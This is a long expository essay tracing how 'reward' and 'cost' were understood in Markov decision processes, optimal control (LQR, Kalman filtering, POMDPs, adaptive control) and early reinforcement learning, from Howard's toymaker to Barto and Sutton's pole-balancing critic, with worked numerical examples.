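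The 1964 paper contains a machine-repair problem with the same four profit figures as the toymaker problem, now as rates per unit of time. A machine earns 6 under normal maintenance or 4 under expensive maintenance, and when it breaks down it loses 3 with the firm's own repair crew or 5 with an outside crew. The expensive options are again better, raising the gain from 1 to 2 as before. The machine works four-ninths of the time under the cheap policy and seven-ninths under the expensive one, the same proportions of time that the toymaker has a toy in favour.

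The machine problem also shows how an analyst arrives at such figures. The outside crew charges 1.5 per unit of time, and restarting the machine costs a fixed 0.5. The crew needs one-seventh of a unit of time on average, so the restart adds $0.5 \times 7 = 3.5$ to the rate, for a total of 5. Howard has combined a wage and a fixed charge into one number that gives the right average, though nobody is billed 5.

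Discounting changes the toymaker's best policy only if the discount factor is below about 0.69. He is then so impatient that the future benefit of spending doesn't cover its cost, and he should never spend anything. Above that, he should spend in both states, which is also the policy with the highest average reward. Blackwell (1962) used this kind of connection in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* to study problems without discounting, which he found substantially more difficult. He treated them as the limit of discounted problems as the factor approaches 1. His results went slightly beyond Howard's, and he thought his method was simpler.

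### Reward as a weight on frequencies

Around 1960, Alan Manne and F. d'Epenoux showed that these problems can also be solved by *linear programming*, a method for maximising a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy linear equations or inequalities. Manne did this for long-run averages and d'Epenoux for discounted totals. Their approach solves for how often to take each action in each state, rather than directly for which action to take next.

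Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of all stages in which the system is in state $s$ and the decision-maker takes action $a$. For the highest average reward, the problem is

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, x(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \;\text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1, \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0$$

The first constraint requires the share of transitions into each state to equal the share of time the system spends there. The second requires the shares to add up to 1. The shares determine the policy, since in each state the decision-maker takes the action with a positive share.

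The toymaker maximises $6x_1 + 4x_2 - 3x_3 - 5x_4$, which has one unknown for each row of the table. The solution is $x_2 = 7/9$ and $x_4 = 2/9$, and the other two are zero. He advertises in seven weeks out of nine and does research in the other two, so his gain is $28/9 - 10/9 = 2$, the same as before. In the discounted version, $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the pair occurs, with later occurrences counting for less.

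Every linear program has a companion problem with the same answer, its *dual*. Here the dual asks for the smallest $g$ for which some set of relative values satisfies

$$g + v_i \ge q_i^k + \sum_j p_{ij}^k\, v_j$$

for every alternative in every state. For the toymaker this gives 2 again. The two versions therefore contain the two ways of describing a policy, by how often things happen and by what each state is worth. Howard, who extended both to his more general model in 1964, preferred to compute with the frequencies. That version has only as many equations as there are states, while the other has one inequality for every alternative.

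In this form, the reward is a fixed coefficient, like a price per kilogram. The calculation has no time steps, so the reward does not arrive at any particular moment. Whoever sets up the program has to enter every coefficient before it can run.

A limit that isn't part of the reward is also easy to add. Suppose the toymaker's bank allows him to spend on advertising or research in at most half of all weeks. He adds the constraint $x_2 + x_4 \le 1/2$, and the best average reward falls from 2 to 1.5. He can reach 1.5 by spending every second week. If his decision may depend only on whether the toy is in favour, he has to choose at random in some weeks to reach 1.5, although randomising never helps without a limit like the bank's. He could not get this result by changing the rewards alone. If each week of spending carried an extra charge of less than 1, he would still spend every week. If the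 charge were more than 1, he would never spend, and at exactly 1 all policies would be equally good.

### What it meant to "receive" a reward

Howard regretted that he could not present the method through its original application. By 1978, he writes, mainly mathematicians worked on the model, and the only other significant application he knew of, in metals futures, was also proprietary. He blamed a gap between the people who had such problems and the people who knew the models. Most readers therefore learned the subject and its vocabulary from invented examples and theorems.

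Howard usually writes that the system earns the reward, and his use of the word has little to do with encouraging anyone. The second chapter of his book, "Markov Processes with Rewards", describes a system that runs by itself and earns or loses money, with nobody making decisions. Alternatives do not appear until the third chapter. In his 1964 paper, he likewise "superimposes" a system of rewards on the process before adding decisions.

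Another of the book's examples, quoted on a University of Texas teaching page, makes the meaning of "reward" explicit. A taxi driver works in three towns. In each he can cruise for passengers or wait at a cab stand, and in two of them he can also wait for a radio call. Each trip has a "reward in monetary units", which Howard defines as the income from the trip after expenses, including the cost of cruising or of driving to the stand. The driver receives this money, but the rewards for every town, alternative and destination are part of the problem's data, which are enough to work out that he should always go to the cab stand.

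When there was nothing to earn, Howard changed the word. The 1964 paper includes an inventory problem in which a firm pays $A$ for each order and $h$ to store an item for one unit of time, with $\lambda$ items demanded per unit of time on average. Since this system "can only lose money", he writes of costs. The average cost of ordering $Q$ items at a time is

$$\frac{\lambda A}{Q} + \frac{h\,(Q+1)}{2}$$

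which is lowest at $Q = \sqrt{2\lambda A/h}$, the Wilson lot-size formula that inventory managers already knew.

Other authors used different terms. Blackwell wrote in 1962 that "we receive an immediate income" $i(s,a)$. In 1965, Barry Brown's *On the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming on a Finite Space Discrete Time Markov Process* described the problem in almost the same words but called this an "immediate return" $r(s,a)$, and referred readers to Howard's book for "occasionally amusing" examples. Cyrus Derman, whose book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes* appeared in 1970, worked with costs. Textbooks often use both terms. Hillier and Lieberman write of "costs (or rewards)", and lecture notes from Leiden University of "expected cost or reward".

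Blackwell lists the income function among the things given at the start, together with the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The problem is to choose a policy from these, and one can do so before receiving any income. The toymaker could therefore find his best policy without reading his account books, whereas the workshop manager learns costs only from the bills and would have to read them. Blackwell's sentence could still easily describe a learner that gets a number from its environment after each action, because "receive" suggests that the income comes from outside and "immediate" that it comes at once.

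Blackwell's 1965 work depends even more clearly on having the whole reward function. He extended the theory to problems with a continuous range of states, such as the level of water in a reservoir. Sudderth, in *Some Finitely Additive Dynamic Programming*, credits him with the first formulation in a general measure-theoretic setting, meaning one that uses the mathematics of averaging over such ranges. Blackwell required the reward function to be *Borel measurable*, which roughly means regular enough for its averages to make sense. He showed by example that the value of the best policy may not be Borel measurable even when the reward function is. A series of payments is not enough to check this condition, because it concerns the function at every state, including those the system never visits. Sudderth still describes the model as a game in which "you" choose an action and "receive a reward".

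Martin Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (1994), which became a standard reference in operations research, uses "reward" for both income and cost. A positive reward is income, and a negative one is a cost. The reward may arrive as a lump sum or build up gradually between decisions, but the decision-maker must know its value, or its expected value, before choosing an action.

Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, returned to Howard's problem with data from a catalogue company. They defined the reward as the net profit from a customer's order less mailing costs, but they still had to estimate the expected reward and the transition probabilities for each state from past records. For this they needed records of customers in similar situations who had and had not received a catalogue. The company had mailed to 59 per cent of its customers in an average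 period, but to 93 per cent of some of the most valuable and as few as 9 per cent of some of the least valuable. If it had never mailed to a certain kind of customer, they could not estimate from the records how such customers would respond.

They tried the resulting policy in a large field test, which supported the model but also showed room for improvement. Before this, they had to decide when to count an order. About 15 per cent of purchases could not be linked to a particular catalogue, so they credited each order to the period in which the customer placed it. This also avoided overstating the profit from mailing. A customer ready to buy will often use an older catalogue if no new one arrives. If the firm credits the order to the new catalogue without subtracting what the old one would have sold, total profit in the accounts is still correct, but mailing gets credit for sales that would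 have happened anyway.

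## The cost function in optimal control

*Optimal control* is the branch of engineering that tries to steer a physical system so as to minimize a cost function, which engineers usually have to choose themselves. Sears could take its rewards from its accounts, but an engineer designing a ship's autopilot has no such record of how bad it is to be two degrees off course, or how much rudder is worth using to correct it.

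Rudolf Kalman solved what became the standard problem of this kind in 1960. According to Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, he published major papers on three subjects that year: this problem, the theory of linear systems and the Kalman filter. The control problem was older, and Kalman traced its modern form to about 1943. Earlier engineers had described a system by how it responds to signals of different frequencies, which was hard to turn into efficient calculations when there were several inputs and outputs. Kalman described it by its state, the smallest set of numbers that determines its future behaviour once the future inputs are known. This is the Markov condition for a system without chance. He could then use Bellman's dynamic programming in discrete time, but for continuous time he turned to an older theory by the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory.

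### The linear-quadratic regulator

Engineers call the system under control the *plant*. In Kalman's problem, the plant is linear, and in discrete time it follows

$$x_{t+1} = F x_t + G u_t$$

where $x_t$ is a list of deviations from the desired values, $u_t$ is the controller's input, and $F$ and $G$ are known matrices. The aim is to minimise the quadratic cost

$$\sum_t \big( x_t^\top Q\, x_t + u_t^\top R\, u_t \big)$$

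The matrices $Q$ and $R$ contain the weights. In the simplest case, the first term is a weighted sum of squared deviations and the second is a weighted sum of squared inputs. The problem is an MDP with continuous states and actions.

With these costs, the lowest total obtainable from a state $x$ is also quadratic, $x^\top P x$ for some matrix $P$. The Bellman equation then becomes an equation for $P$ alone, the *Riccati equation*:

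$$P = Q + F^\top P F - F^\top P G\,(G^\top P G + R)^{-1} G^\top P F$$

The best control, called the *linear-quadratic regulator*, is $u = -Cx$, where the *gain* $C$ is $(G^\top P G + R)^{-1} G^\top P F$.

With a single state and a single input, one can do the calculation by hand. Let the plant be $x' = x + u$, where $x'$ is the next state, and let the cost of each step be $x^2 + u^2$. If the lowest total cost from $x$ is $p x^2$, then

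$$p x^2 = \min_u \big[\, x^2 + u^2 + p\,(x+u)^2 \,\big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -\frac{p}{1+p}\,x$. Substituting this back gives $p = 1 + \frac{p}{1+p}$, which simplifies to $p^2 = p + 1$. The positive solution is about 1.618, so the control is $u = -0.618x$. A deviation of 10 falls to 3.8, then 1.5, then 0.6, at a total cost of about 162.

If the process ends after a fixed number of steps, the gain depends on how many remain. With one step left, the best input is zero because nothing afterwards counts toward the cost. The workshop's owner kept a worn machine at the last stage for the same reason. The gain is 1/2 with two steps left, 3/5 with three, and 8/13 with four, which is already close to 0.618.

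### The weights as a specification

If the engineer puts a weight of 10 on $u^2$, the equation becomes $p^2 = p + 10$. Then $p$ is about 3.70 and the gain falls to about 0.27. The controller uses less effort, so a deviation of 10 is still 3.9 after three steps. Multiplying both original weights by 10 also multiplies $p$ by 10, so the gain stays at 0.618. Someone who knew the plant and tried to infer the weights from the controller's behaviour could therefore recover only their ratio.

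That ratio often compares quantities with no common unit. In *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas (2019) gives the example of a material passing through a row of ovens, where a number $r$ weights the squared error in the final temperature against the energy used. The example takes $r$ as given, but someone has to choose it by deciding how much energy a reduction in temperature error is worth.

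The choice of a quadratic cost sometimes has a physical or commercial reason. The Swedish control engineer Karl Johan Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, cites a ship's autopilot, for which the drag from the rudder and the angle of the hull is roughly quadratic. He also defends minimising the variance of a product's quality. A customer rejects a batch if too much of it falls outside the agreed limits, so a manufacturer aims well inside them. With less variation, the manufacturer can aim closer to the limit at the same risk of rejection and save raw material or energy. But Åström calls the quadratic criterion "often controversial" and finds it hard in most cases to assign penalties to combinations of state and control variables.

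Engineers often choose the weights by trial and error, computing the gain, simulating the plant, and changing the weights if they dislike the result. Bernhard and Deschamps call this *quadratic synthesis* and describe it as the main tool in the design of the Apollo control systems. The method is convenient because engineers can roughly predict the effect of changing a weight. Because the weights are chosen this way, the cost function need not accurately represent what anyone wants. For example, an engineer who finds the ride too rough will raise the weight on the input without asking whether roughness is that much worse than previously assumed.

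A cost function can also be wrong. Suppose the plant is $x' = 2x + u$ and the engineer puts a weight on $u^2$ but none on $x^2$. The optimal control is to do nothing, which has zero total cost even though the deviation doubles at every step. Kalman's conditions for a stable regulator exclude this case. *Controllability* requires that some sequence of inputs can bring any state to zero. *Observability* requires here that every deviation eventually shows up in the quantities that the cost penalises. These conditions prevent an unstable optimum, but they do not determine whether the weights are sensible. Kalman and two co-authors wrote in 1969, in a passage that Klein quotes, that control theory deals only with mathematical models of certain aspects of the real world.

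Like the operator of Bellman's machine, the controller needs only the result of the calculation. It measures $x$ and multiplies it by −0.618, without using the weights or the cost of a step.

### A cost the controller does not observe

The regulator above needs an exact measurement of the state, but most instruments are noisy and measure only part of it. Suppose the plant is now $x' = x + u + v$ and the instrument shows $y = x + w$, where $v$ and $w$ are independent random errors with a variance of 1. Kalman's filter supplies an estimate $\hat{x}$, and the controller uses it in place of the state:

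$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + u + 0.618\,(y - \hat{x}), \qquad u = -0.618\,\hat{x}$$

The same number appears in both the filter and the control, but in the filter it comes from the variances of the errors, through a Riccati equation of the same form as before, and in the control it comes from the weights. If the engineer raises the weight on $u^2$ to 10, the number in the control drops to 0.27 and the number in the filter does not change. For normally distributed errors, this combination of filter and control is optimal. This result is known as the *separation theorem*, and Joseph and Tou first proved it in 1961 for a discrete-time version of the problem.

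The cost of each step is still $x^2 + u^2$, where $x$ is the true deviation. The controller never receives this number. If it did, it could subtract $u^2$, which it knows, and take the square root to get the exact size of the deviation, though not its sign. Sending the cost to the controller would therefore amount to giving it a second, noiseless instrument.

Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, treated the general problem, now known as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. Its controller cannot see the state and has to choose each action from the past outputs and actions. Everything useful in that history is contained in the *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given what the controller has observed so far. The belief can therefore take the place of the state in the Bellman equation. With $c(s,a)$ for the cost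 of action $a$ in state $s$,

$$V(b) = \min_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)\, c(s,a) + \sum_y P(y \mid b,a)\, V(b_y) \Big]$$

Here $b$ is the current belief, $y$ is a possible output, and $b_y$ is the belief after using Bayes' rule to revise $b$ in light of $y$. The equation is for a fixed number of stages, and the $V$ on the right is the value with one stage fewer. The cost appears only as an average over the belief and is not one of the outputs used to revise it.

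Suppose the workshop manager knows the table of costs and the chance of wear but can no longer tell by looking whether the machine is good or worn. Replacement costs 3 at any time. The best policy then depends on whether the manager receives the bills.

| What the manager sees | Best policy | Average cost per stage |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the machine | Replace it as soon as it is worn | 1 |
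| Only the bills | Run it until a bill for 2 arrives, then replace it | 1.25 |
| Neither | Run it for two stages, then replace it | 1.33 |

Without bills, the manager knows that a new machine is good in its first stage and has an even chance of being worn in its second. Replacing it in the third stage gives an expected cost of 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 over three stages, or about 1.33 per stage. Replacing it one stage earlier would raise the average to 1.5, and one stage later to 1.375. With bills, a charge of 2 shows that the machine is worn, and the manager replaces it in the next stage. A new machine runs for one stage at no cost and then, on average, for two more, the last of which brings the charge of 2. Replacement costs 3, so the average cycle costs 5 over four stages, or 1.25 per stage.

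When the manager could see the machine, an owner with the table and a manager with the bills had the same best policy. Here the manager has the table in the last two rows, and the bills still save money because they are evidence about the machine's state. So whenever the state is hidden, a formulation in which the decision-maker always receives the cost is a different problem from Åström's. Which formulation is right depends on the case. For example, a manufacturer may find out what a worn machine has cost only when customers return the goods months later.

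*The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) also used machine maintenance as its illustration. Smallwood and Sondik showed that the best expected payoff is a convex function of the belief. With two states, a manager who is unsure which state the machine is in can expect no more than the average of the payoffs expected if each state were known for certain. Extra evidence, including an observed cost, can therefore help, and cannot harm, a decision-maker who uses it properly.

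### What adaptive control left unknown

Kalman's controller needs a model of the plant, and engineers often lack one. In *adaptive control*, the controller improves its model while it runs. Åström's 1975 survey treats the model's unknown constants as another case of hidden state, adding them to the state as components that never change.

Take the plant $y' = y + bu + e$, where the controller measures $y$ exactly, $e$ is random noise, and nobody knows how strongly the input acts, so $b$ is unknown. The criterion is to keep the expected value of $y^2$ as small as possible. If $b$ were known, the best control would be $u = -y/b$. An obvious approach is to put the current estimate $\hat{b}$ in place of $b$, which engineers call *certainty equivalence*. The alternative is to minimise the expected $y^2$ at the next step, taking the variance $\sigma^2$ of the belief about $b$ into account:

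$$u = -\frac{\hat{b}}{\hat{b}^2 + \sigma^2}\; y$$

If the estimate of $b$ is 0.1 and the variance is 1, certainty equivalence gives $u = -10y$, a large input based on a poor estimate. The second formula, *cautious control*, gives about $-0.1y$, but an input this small provides very little information about $b$. If $b$ drifts over time, the estimate can then get worse, which makes the next input even smaller. Åström reports that the control signal can stay near zero for long periods, a fault known as the turn-off effect.

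The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out around 1960 that a good controller must both direct the plant and investigate it, which sometimes means using an input that costs more now because of what it will reveal. Solving the Bellman equation over beliefs gives this *dual control* automatically, but the calculation is enormous. Even with three state variables, the belief is a probability distribution over three-dimensional space, and the value function has to assign a number to every such distribution. Åström writes that the intense interest in this theory in the 1960s ended in despair. One approximate dual controller needed 45 seconds of computing time on a UNIVAC 1108, a large mainframe.

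Industry used simpler *self-tuning regulators*, which estimate the constants from inputs and outputs and then apply a rule such as certainty equivalence. By 1975 they had run on paper machines, an ore crusher and a supertanker. All these designs collect information only about the plant. A self-tuning regulator keeps revising its estimate of $b$, but it does not revise the criterion, which the engineer fixed when designing it. If the supertanker's owner decides that rudder movements matter more than the criterion allows for, running the regulator longer will not change the weight it gives them.

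Bertsekas matches the terms of reinforcement learning to those of optimal control. The agent is the controller, the environment is the system, and the reward is the cost with its sign reversed. These translations are correct for the equations, but they don't specify what information the controller receives. In the control problems above, the controller receives the plant's output, while the cost function stays with the engineer. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) describes a controller that observes the state, selects an action and "receives" a reward. The controller may not know the probabilities of the rewards or the next states, so it may have to learn about the criterion as well as the system. The paper suggests that one way to do this is to estimate both sets of probabilities from experience and then compute a policy by dynamic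 programming.

They also explain why an engineer might want to pose the problem in this form. An ordinary tracking controller needs to be given the path each limb should follow, and for a walking robot nobody may be able to write that path down. The engineer can still specify that the robot should move forward, keep its balance and avoid damage, but must decide how heavily to penalize a fall relative to forward progress.

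## Pole balancing and reinforcement as an input to a learning machine

The idea that a controller "receives" its reward came from the psychology of animal learning. Around 1900 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever, with food outside. A cat scratched and pushed at everything until it happened to open the door, and over many trials the useless movements dropped out. In 1911 Thorndike stated a general rule, the *law of effect*, that a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur in it, while discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

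Satisfaction serves as the reward here, and it happens to the cat after the cat acts. The experimenter chooses the food, but the cat's nature determines how satisfying it is. The experimenter can mistakenly choose food the cat doesn't want, but it would make little sense to call the cat's satisfaction mistaken. The law doesn't require the cat to understand that the loop opens the door. In *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges* (2019), Andrew Barto notes that psychologists dispute the law and have modified it, but he calls this kind of learning the basic principle of reinforcement learning.

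### Pleasure, pain and checkers

In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing sketched a machine that would choose at random whenever it had no instruction for a situation, and tentatively record the choice. A "pain" stimulus would cancel all the tentative records, and a "pleasure" stimulus would make them permanent. Marvin Minsky, later a founder of artificial intelligence research, described an analog network that learned from reinforcement in his 1954 Princeton dissertation. A few years earlier he had built a machine whose operator gave the reward by pressing a button, which made the connections that had just carried a signal more likely to carry one again.

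Both machines treat all recent choices alike, which works badly when the reward comes late. A checkers player may make thirty good moves and one terrible one, and lose. Punishing all of these moves would mostly discourage good ones. In 1961 Minsky used the term *credit assignment problem* for the problem of dividing the credit or blame for a result among the many decisions that led to it.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had already found a partial answer in a program that learned checkers by playing against itself. The program scored each board position with a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards, assuming it would always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest. This gave the present position a second, "backed-up" score. If the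 program scored a position at 2 directly and at 5 after looking ahead, it adjusted its weights to bring the 2 closer to the 5, so it could credit a move long before the game ended.

Samuel's program received no reward from outside. Instead, it counted the pieces itself and used piece advantage, which Samuel chose because it correlates closely with winning. If the program had scored every position at zero, its scores would always have matched its later ones. To tie the scores to the game, Samuel gave piece advantage a large weight that learning could not change. According to Barto, the program learned to beat Samuel but never reached the level of expert players.

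### A critic instead of a teacher

Other researchers soon turned to recognising patterns from labelled examples, where a teacher supplies the right answer and the machine reduces the difference between that answer and its own output. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a network that learned from reinforcement in 1954, but devoted their next paper entirely to classification and generalisation. Barto argues that many people confused learning from labelled examples with learning by trial and error. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff compared their well-known method of correcting errors to a boss looking for a better worker by trial and error.

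Correction and evaluation give a learner different information. If a machine outputs 7 and a teacher says it should have been 9, the machine knows which way to move and how far. If a critic only scores the output four out of ten, the machine has to try 6 or 8 to find out whether either is better. But the critic's job is easier, because a critic doesn't need to know the right output or even see the actual one. For example, anybody can see that a pole has fallen over without knowing which push was wrong.

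Widrow returned to the subject in 1973 with Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra, and they called it "learning with a critic". Their program played blackjack, and the result of each hand served as the reward. After a win, the program adjusted its weights as if a teacher had approved every decision in the hand. After a loss, it adjusted them as if a teacher had wanted the opposite decision every time. This is a crude way to assign credit, but good decisions lead to wins more often than bad ones do, so many of the errors in credit cancel out over many hands.

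Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, suggested in 1972 that a single neuron might learn in this way. In his theory, each neuron is a hedonist that tries to get more of some inputs and less of others, its equivalents of pleasure and pain. Signals from other cells serve as the reward, and nobody sets them. In the Communications of the ACM interview *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Barto and Richard Sutton recall that Klopf thought intelligence was about maximising, and so rejected the view, held by many biologists, that living things mainly try to keep their condition steady. Klopf got the Air Force to fund a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to find out whether his hypothesis was worth pursuing. Barto joined it as a researcher in the late 1970s, and Sutton followed as a graduate student about a year later.

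### The cart and the pole

Barto and Sutton tested their ideas on a task that Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had used in Britain in 1968. A hinge joins a pole to a cart on a short, straight track. At every step the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force, and the trial ends when the pole leans too far or the cart reaches the end of the track. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. In a later program for the task, which Colorado State University hosts, the cart can move 2.4 metres either way from the centre, the pole can lean 12 degrees, and the controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds.

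Michie and Chambers divided the range of each number into a few intervals. Each combination of intervals formed a "box", and their program, BOXES, stored a decision in each of the 225 boxes. *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars* (Politis and Licata, 1983) explains how such a program learns. It starts with random decisions. When the cart and pole enter a box, a clock in that box starts, and at the end of the trial the clock shows how long the system lasted from there. The program then reverses the decisions in the boxes it used and tries again. Once a box has a time for both decisions, the program keeps the decision with the longer time.

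In BOXES, time until failure serves as the reward. The program measures this time itself, and the only outside information it needs is that the trial has ended. Because it learns only when it fails, it learns more slowly as it gets better at balancing.

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, gave the task to a system with two neuron-like elements. They divided the states of the cart and pole into 162 boxes, using three intervals for the cart's position, three for its speed, six for the pole's angle and three for its angular speed. At each step, the system received the number of the current box and a reinforcement signal $r$, which was 0 while the trial continued and −1 when it failed.

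The *associative search element* (ASE) chooses the push. It has a weight $w_i$ for each box $i$. It adds a little random noise to the weight of the current box, then pushes right if the result is zero or more and left if it is negative. Since all the weights start at zero, the noise determines the first choices. The element also keeps a fading record of its recent pushes, called their *eligibility*:

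$$e_i(t+1) = \delta\, e_i(t) + (1-\delta)\, y(t)\, x_i(t)$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 for the current box and 0 for all others, $y$ is 1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left, and $\delta$ determines how quickly the record fades. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a push made ten steps ago keeps about 35 per cent of its original eligibility, and one made fifty steps ago keeps about half of one per cent. Reinforcement changes the weights in proportion to eligibility:

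$$w_i(t+1) = w_i(t) + \alpha\, r(t)\, e_i(t)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose the controller pushed right in some box just before the pole fell. The eligibility of that box is positive and $r$ is −1, so its weight falls and the controller becomes less likely to push right there. If it had pushed left, the eligibility would be negative, the weight would rise, and a push to the left would become less likely. This is the part of Thorndike's law that deals with discomfort, written as arithmetic.

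### An internal critic

On its own, this element would have the same weakness as BOXES. In a trial of 10,000 steps, it would receive 9,999 zeros and a single −1. Barto and colleagues therefore added an *adaptive critic element* (ACE), which learns to predict failure and turns changes in its predictions into reinforcement.

The critic also has a weight $v_i$ for each box. The weight of the current box is its prediction $p(t)$ of the discounted reinforcement still to come. At each step it calculates

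$$\hat{r}(t) = r(t) + \gamma\, p(t) - p(t-1)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the search element learns from this internal signal $\hat{r}$ instead of $r$. The critic corrects its own weights with the same number:

$$v_i(t+1) = v_i(t) + \beta\, \hat{r}(t)\, \bar{x}_i(t)$$

Here $\beta$ is another learning speed and $\bar{x}_i$ is a fading record of recent visits to box $i$, whichever way the controller pushed there.

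All predictions are zero in the first trial, so the internal signal is the same as the external one. Suppose the trial ends with a fall from a box in which the pole leans, and this lowers the prediction for that box to −0.5. In the second trial, the cart and pole enter that box from one in which the pole is nearly upright. With a discount factor of 0.95, the internal signal is $0.95 \times (-0.5) - 0 = -0.475$. This negative signal punishes the push that let the pole lean, while the pole is still up. It also lowers the prediction for the nearly upright box, so in later trials the punishment can come even earlier.

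Suppose that after more trials the predictions are −0.2 for the nearly upright box and −0.6 for the leaning one. After a fall, the system is in no box, so $p(t)$ is zero.

| Change | External signal | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly upright to leaning | 0 | −0.37 |
| Leaning to nearly upright | 0 | 0.41 |
| Leaning to failure | −1 | −0.40 |

The controller now gets a reward for saving the pole, although the external signal is never positive. A fall brings a smaller punishment than before because the critic partly predicted it. If the prediction for the leaning box were −1, the fall would bring no punishment.

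One might worry that the critic has replaced the original task with another. For a fixed set of predictions it has not, which we can check by adding up the internal signals over a trial that starts at time 0 and fails at time $T$. Apart from the first, each prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \hat{r}(t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(t) - p(0)$$

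If the pole goes from nearly upright to leaning and then falls, the internal total is $-0.37 + 0.95 \times (-0.40) = -0.75$. The external total is −0.95, and subtracting the first prediction of −0.2 also gives −0.75. The internal critic therefore changes the timing of praise and blame, but it cannot give a worse way of balancing a higher total from the same start. In practice the predictions change during learning, and the search element gives most weight to its latest pushes, so a critic with little training can still steer the search wrongly for a while.

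Barto and colleagues wrote the rule for the external signal, and their cart-and-pole simulation applied it. The learner computes the internal signal, $\hat{r}$, itself. If a wrong prediction makes the internal signal wrong, later external signals can correct it, but the learner has no way to correct the external signal. The internal signal is also both an error and an evaluation, which earlier researchers had confused. The critic uses it as an error, the difference between a prediction and what followed, while for the search element it evaluates a push without indicating what the right push would have been.

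The idea for the critic came from animal research. A click that regularly comes before food can itself strengthen a response. Barto told Communications of the ACM that the method is based on the theory that predictors of reward act as reward.

### The comparison with BOXES

Barto and colleagues ran their own version of BOXES on the same simulated cart and pole, with the end of each trial as its only feedback. Politis and Licata report that after about 100 trials it kept the pole balanced for an average of 4,000 steps, or 80 seconds at 0.02 seconds a step. The system with the internal critic was balancing the pole for more than 60,000 steps, or 20 minutes, before the end of its hundredth trial.

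The original BOXES program reached 72,000 steps only after 600 trials. A controller could therefore learn the task without a critic, but the critic greatly reduced the number of failures needed. The size of this advantage depends partly on the version of BOXES used for comparison. The University of New South Wales's *BOXES* page describes a simpler version that needs fewer trials than the original.

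How fast a controller learns also depends on what one counts. Politis and Licata point out that trials get longer as a controller improves, so a controller that needs fewer trials may still take more time to learn. They preferred to measure the total time across all trials. For a real pole that might break when it falls, though, the number of failures could matter more.

Politis and Licata, of the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, wrote their own simulation to test the method. They had found an error in the Massachusetts program. When they corrected it, the pole reached its limit within a single step and the controller could not learn. They then made the pole 10 metres long instead of 0.25, and the controller learned. In a typical run it passed 10,000 steps during its 28th trial, having visited only 78 of the 162 boxes. It failed to learn when it could act only every 0.2 seconds.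 Their results support the method but do not confirm the 1983 figures, because they changed the pole.

In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) later tried the controller on a real pole, which they believed nobody had done before. The controller's performance improved as it learned.

### Why the learner had to receive its reward

Kalman's regulator needed no reward signal because an engineer had used a model of the plant and a cost function to calculate the control in advance. The pole-balancing learner was given neither a model of how a push affects the pole nor a definition of failure. It therefore could not calculate a policy and could improve only through feedback on its attempts.

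Barto and colleagues could have given the controller the rule that produces the −1, along with the four state numbers. The rule is short, since it only compares the pole's angle and the cart's position with their limits. Without the dynamics, the controller would still have had to learn which way to push, but the states to avoid would have been specified from the start.

Barto and colleagues withheld the rule because the pole stood in for the problem of a single element in a large network. They argue that such an element faces a learning problem at least as difficult as this version of pole balancing. The element has access to its own inputs and output but not to what the rest of the network does with the output. A neuron that helps to move an arm has no description of the joints and muscles, or of what the movement is for. At most it can receive some signal of how the movement turned out.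 Similarly, an animal can taste food but has no table of what each food is worth. The project was concerned with both networks and animal learning, and by 1990 Barto, Sutton and Watkins were presenting a model of animal conditioning as a method for solving engineering problems.

An engineer with a simulated pole could choose whether to give the learner the reward function, but anyone modelling a neuron could not. Politis and Licata, who wanted to use the method to focus radar images, liked it because a critic needs less information than a teacher. They still had to invent a suitable signal. In one test, the controller had to find the number $x$ at which a function is smallest. To make this resemble pole balancing, they built an unstable process with a second variable that grew unless the function was decreasing, and sent −1 when either variable went out of bounds. One trial ended in failure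 with $x$ close to the correct answer, because the second variable had grown too large. The failure signal was correct under their rule, but the rule only roughly matched the goal of finding the minimum.

### Strengthening a response and stating a goal

Jervis and Fallside describe balancing as a "by-product" of avoiding a cost signal. The −1 signal does not specify that the pole should stand upright. Politis and Licata found that their trained controller kept the cart and pole moving through the same cycle of states. A quadratic cost would penalize every deviation in that cycle, but the failure signal penalizes none of them as long as the cart and pole stay within their limits. An engineer who wants the pole to stand still would need a different signal, because this one does not reward stillness, however long the controller trains.

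Reinforcement changes the search element's weights, and the element then keeps no record of it. To choose a push, the element uses only the current box's weight and some noise. With the signal switched off and the weights frozen after training, the controller would balance the pole as well as before.

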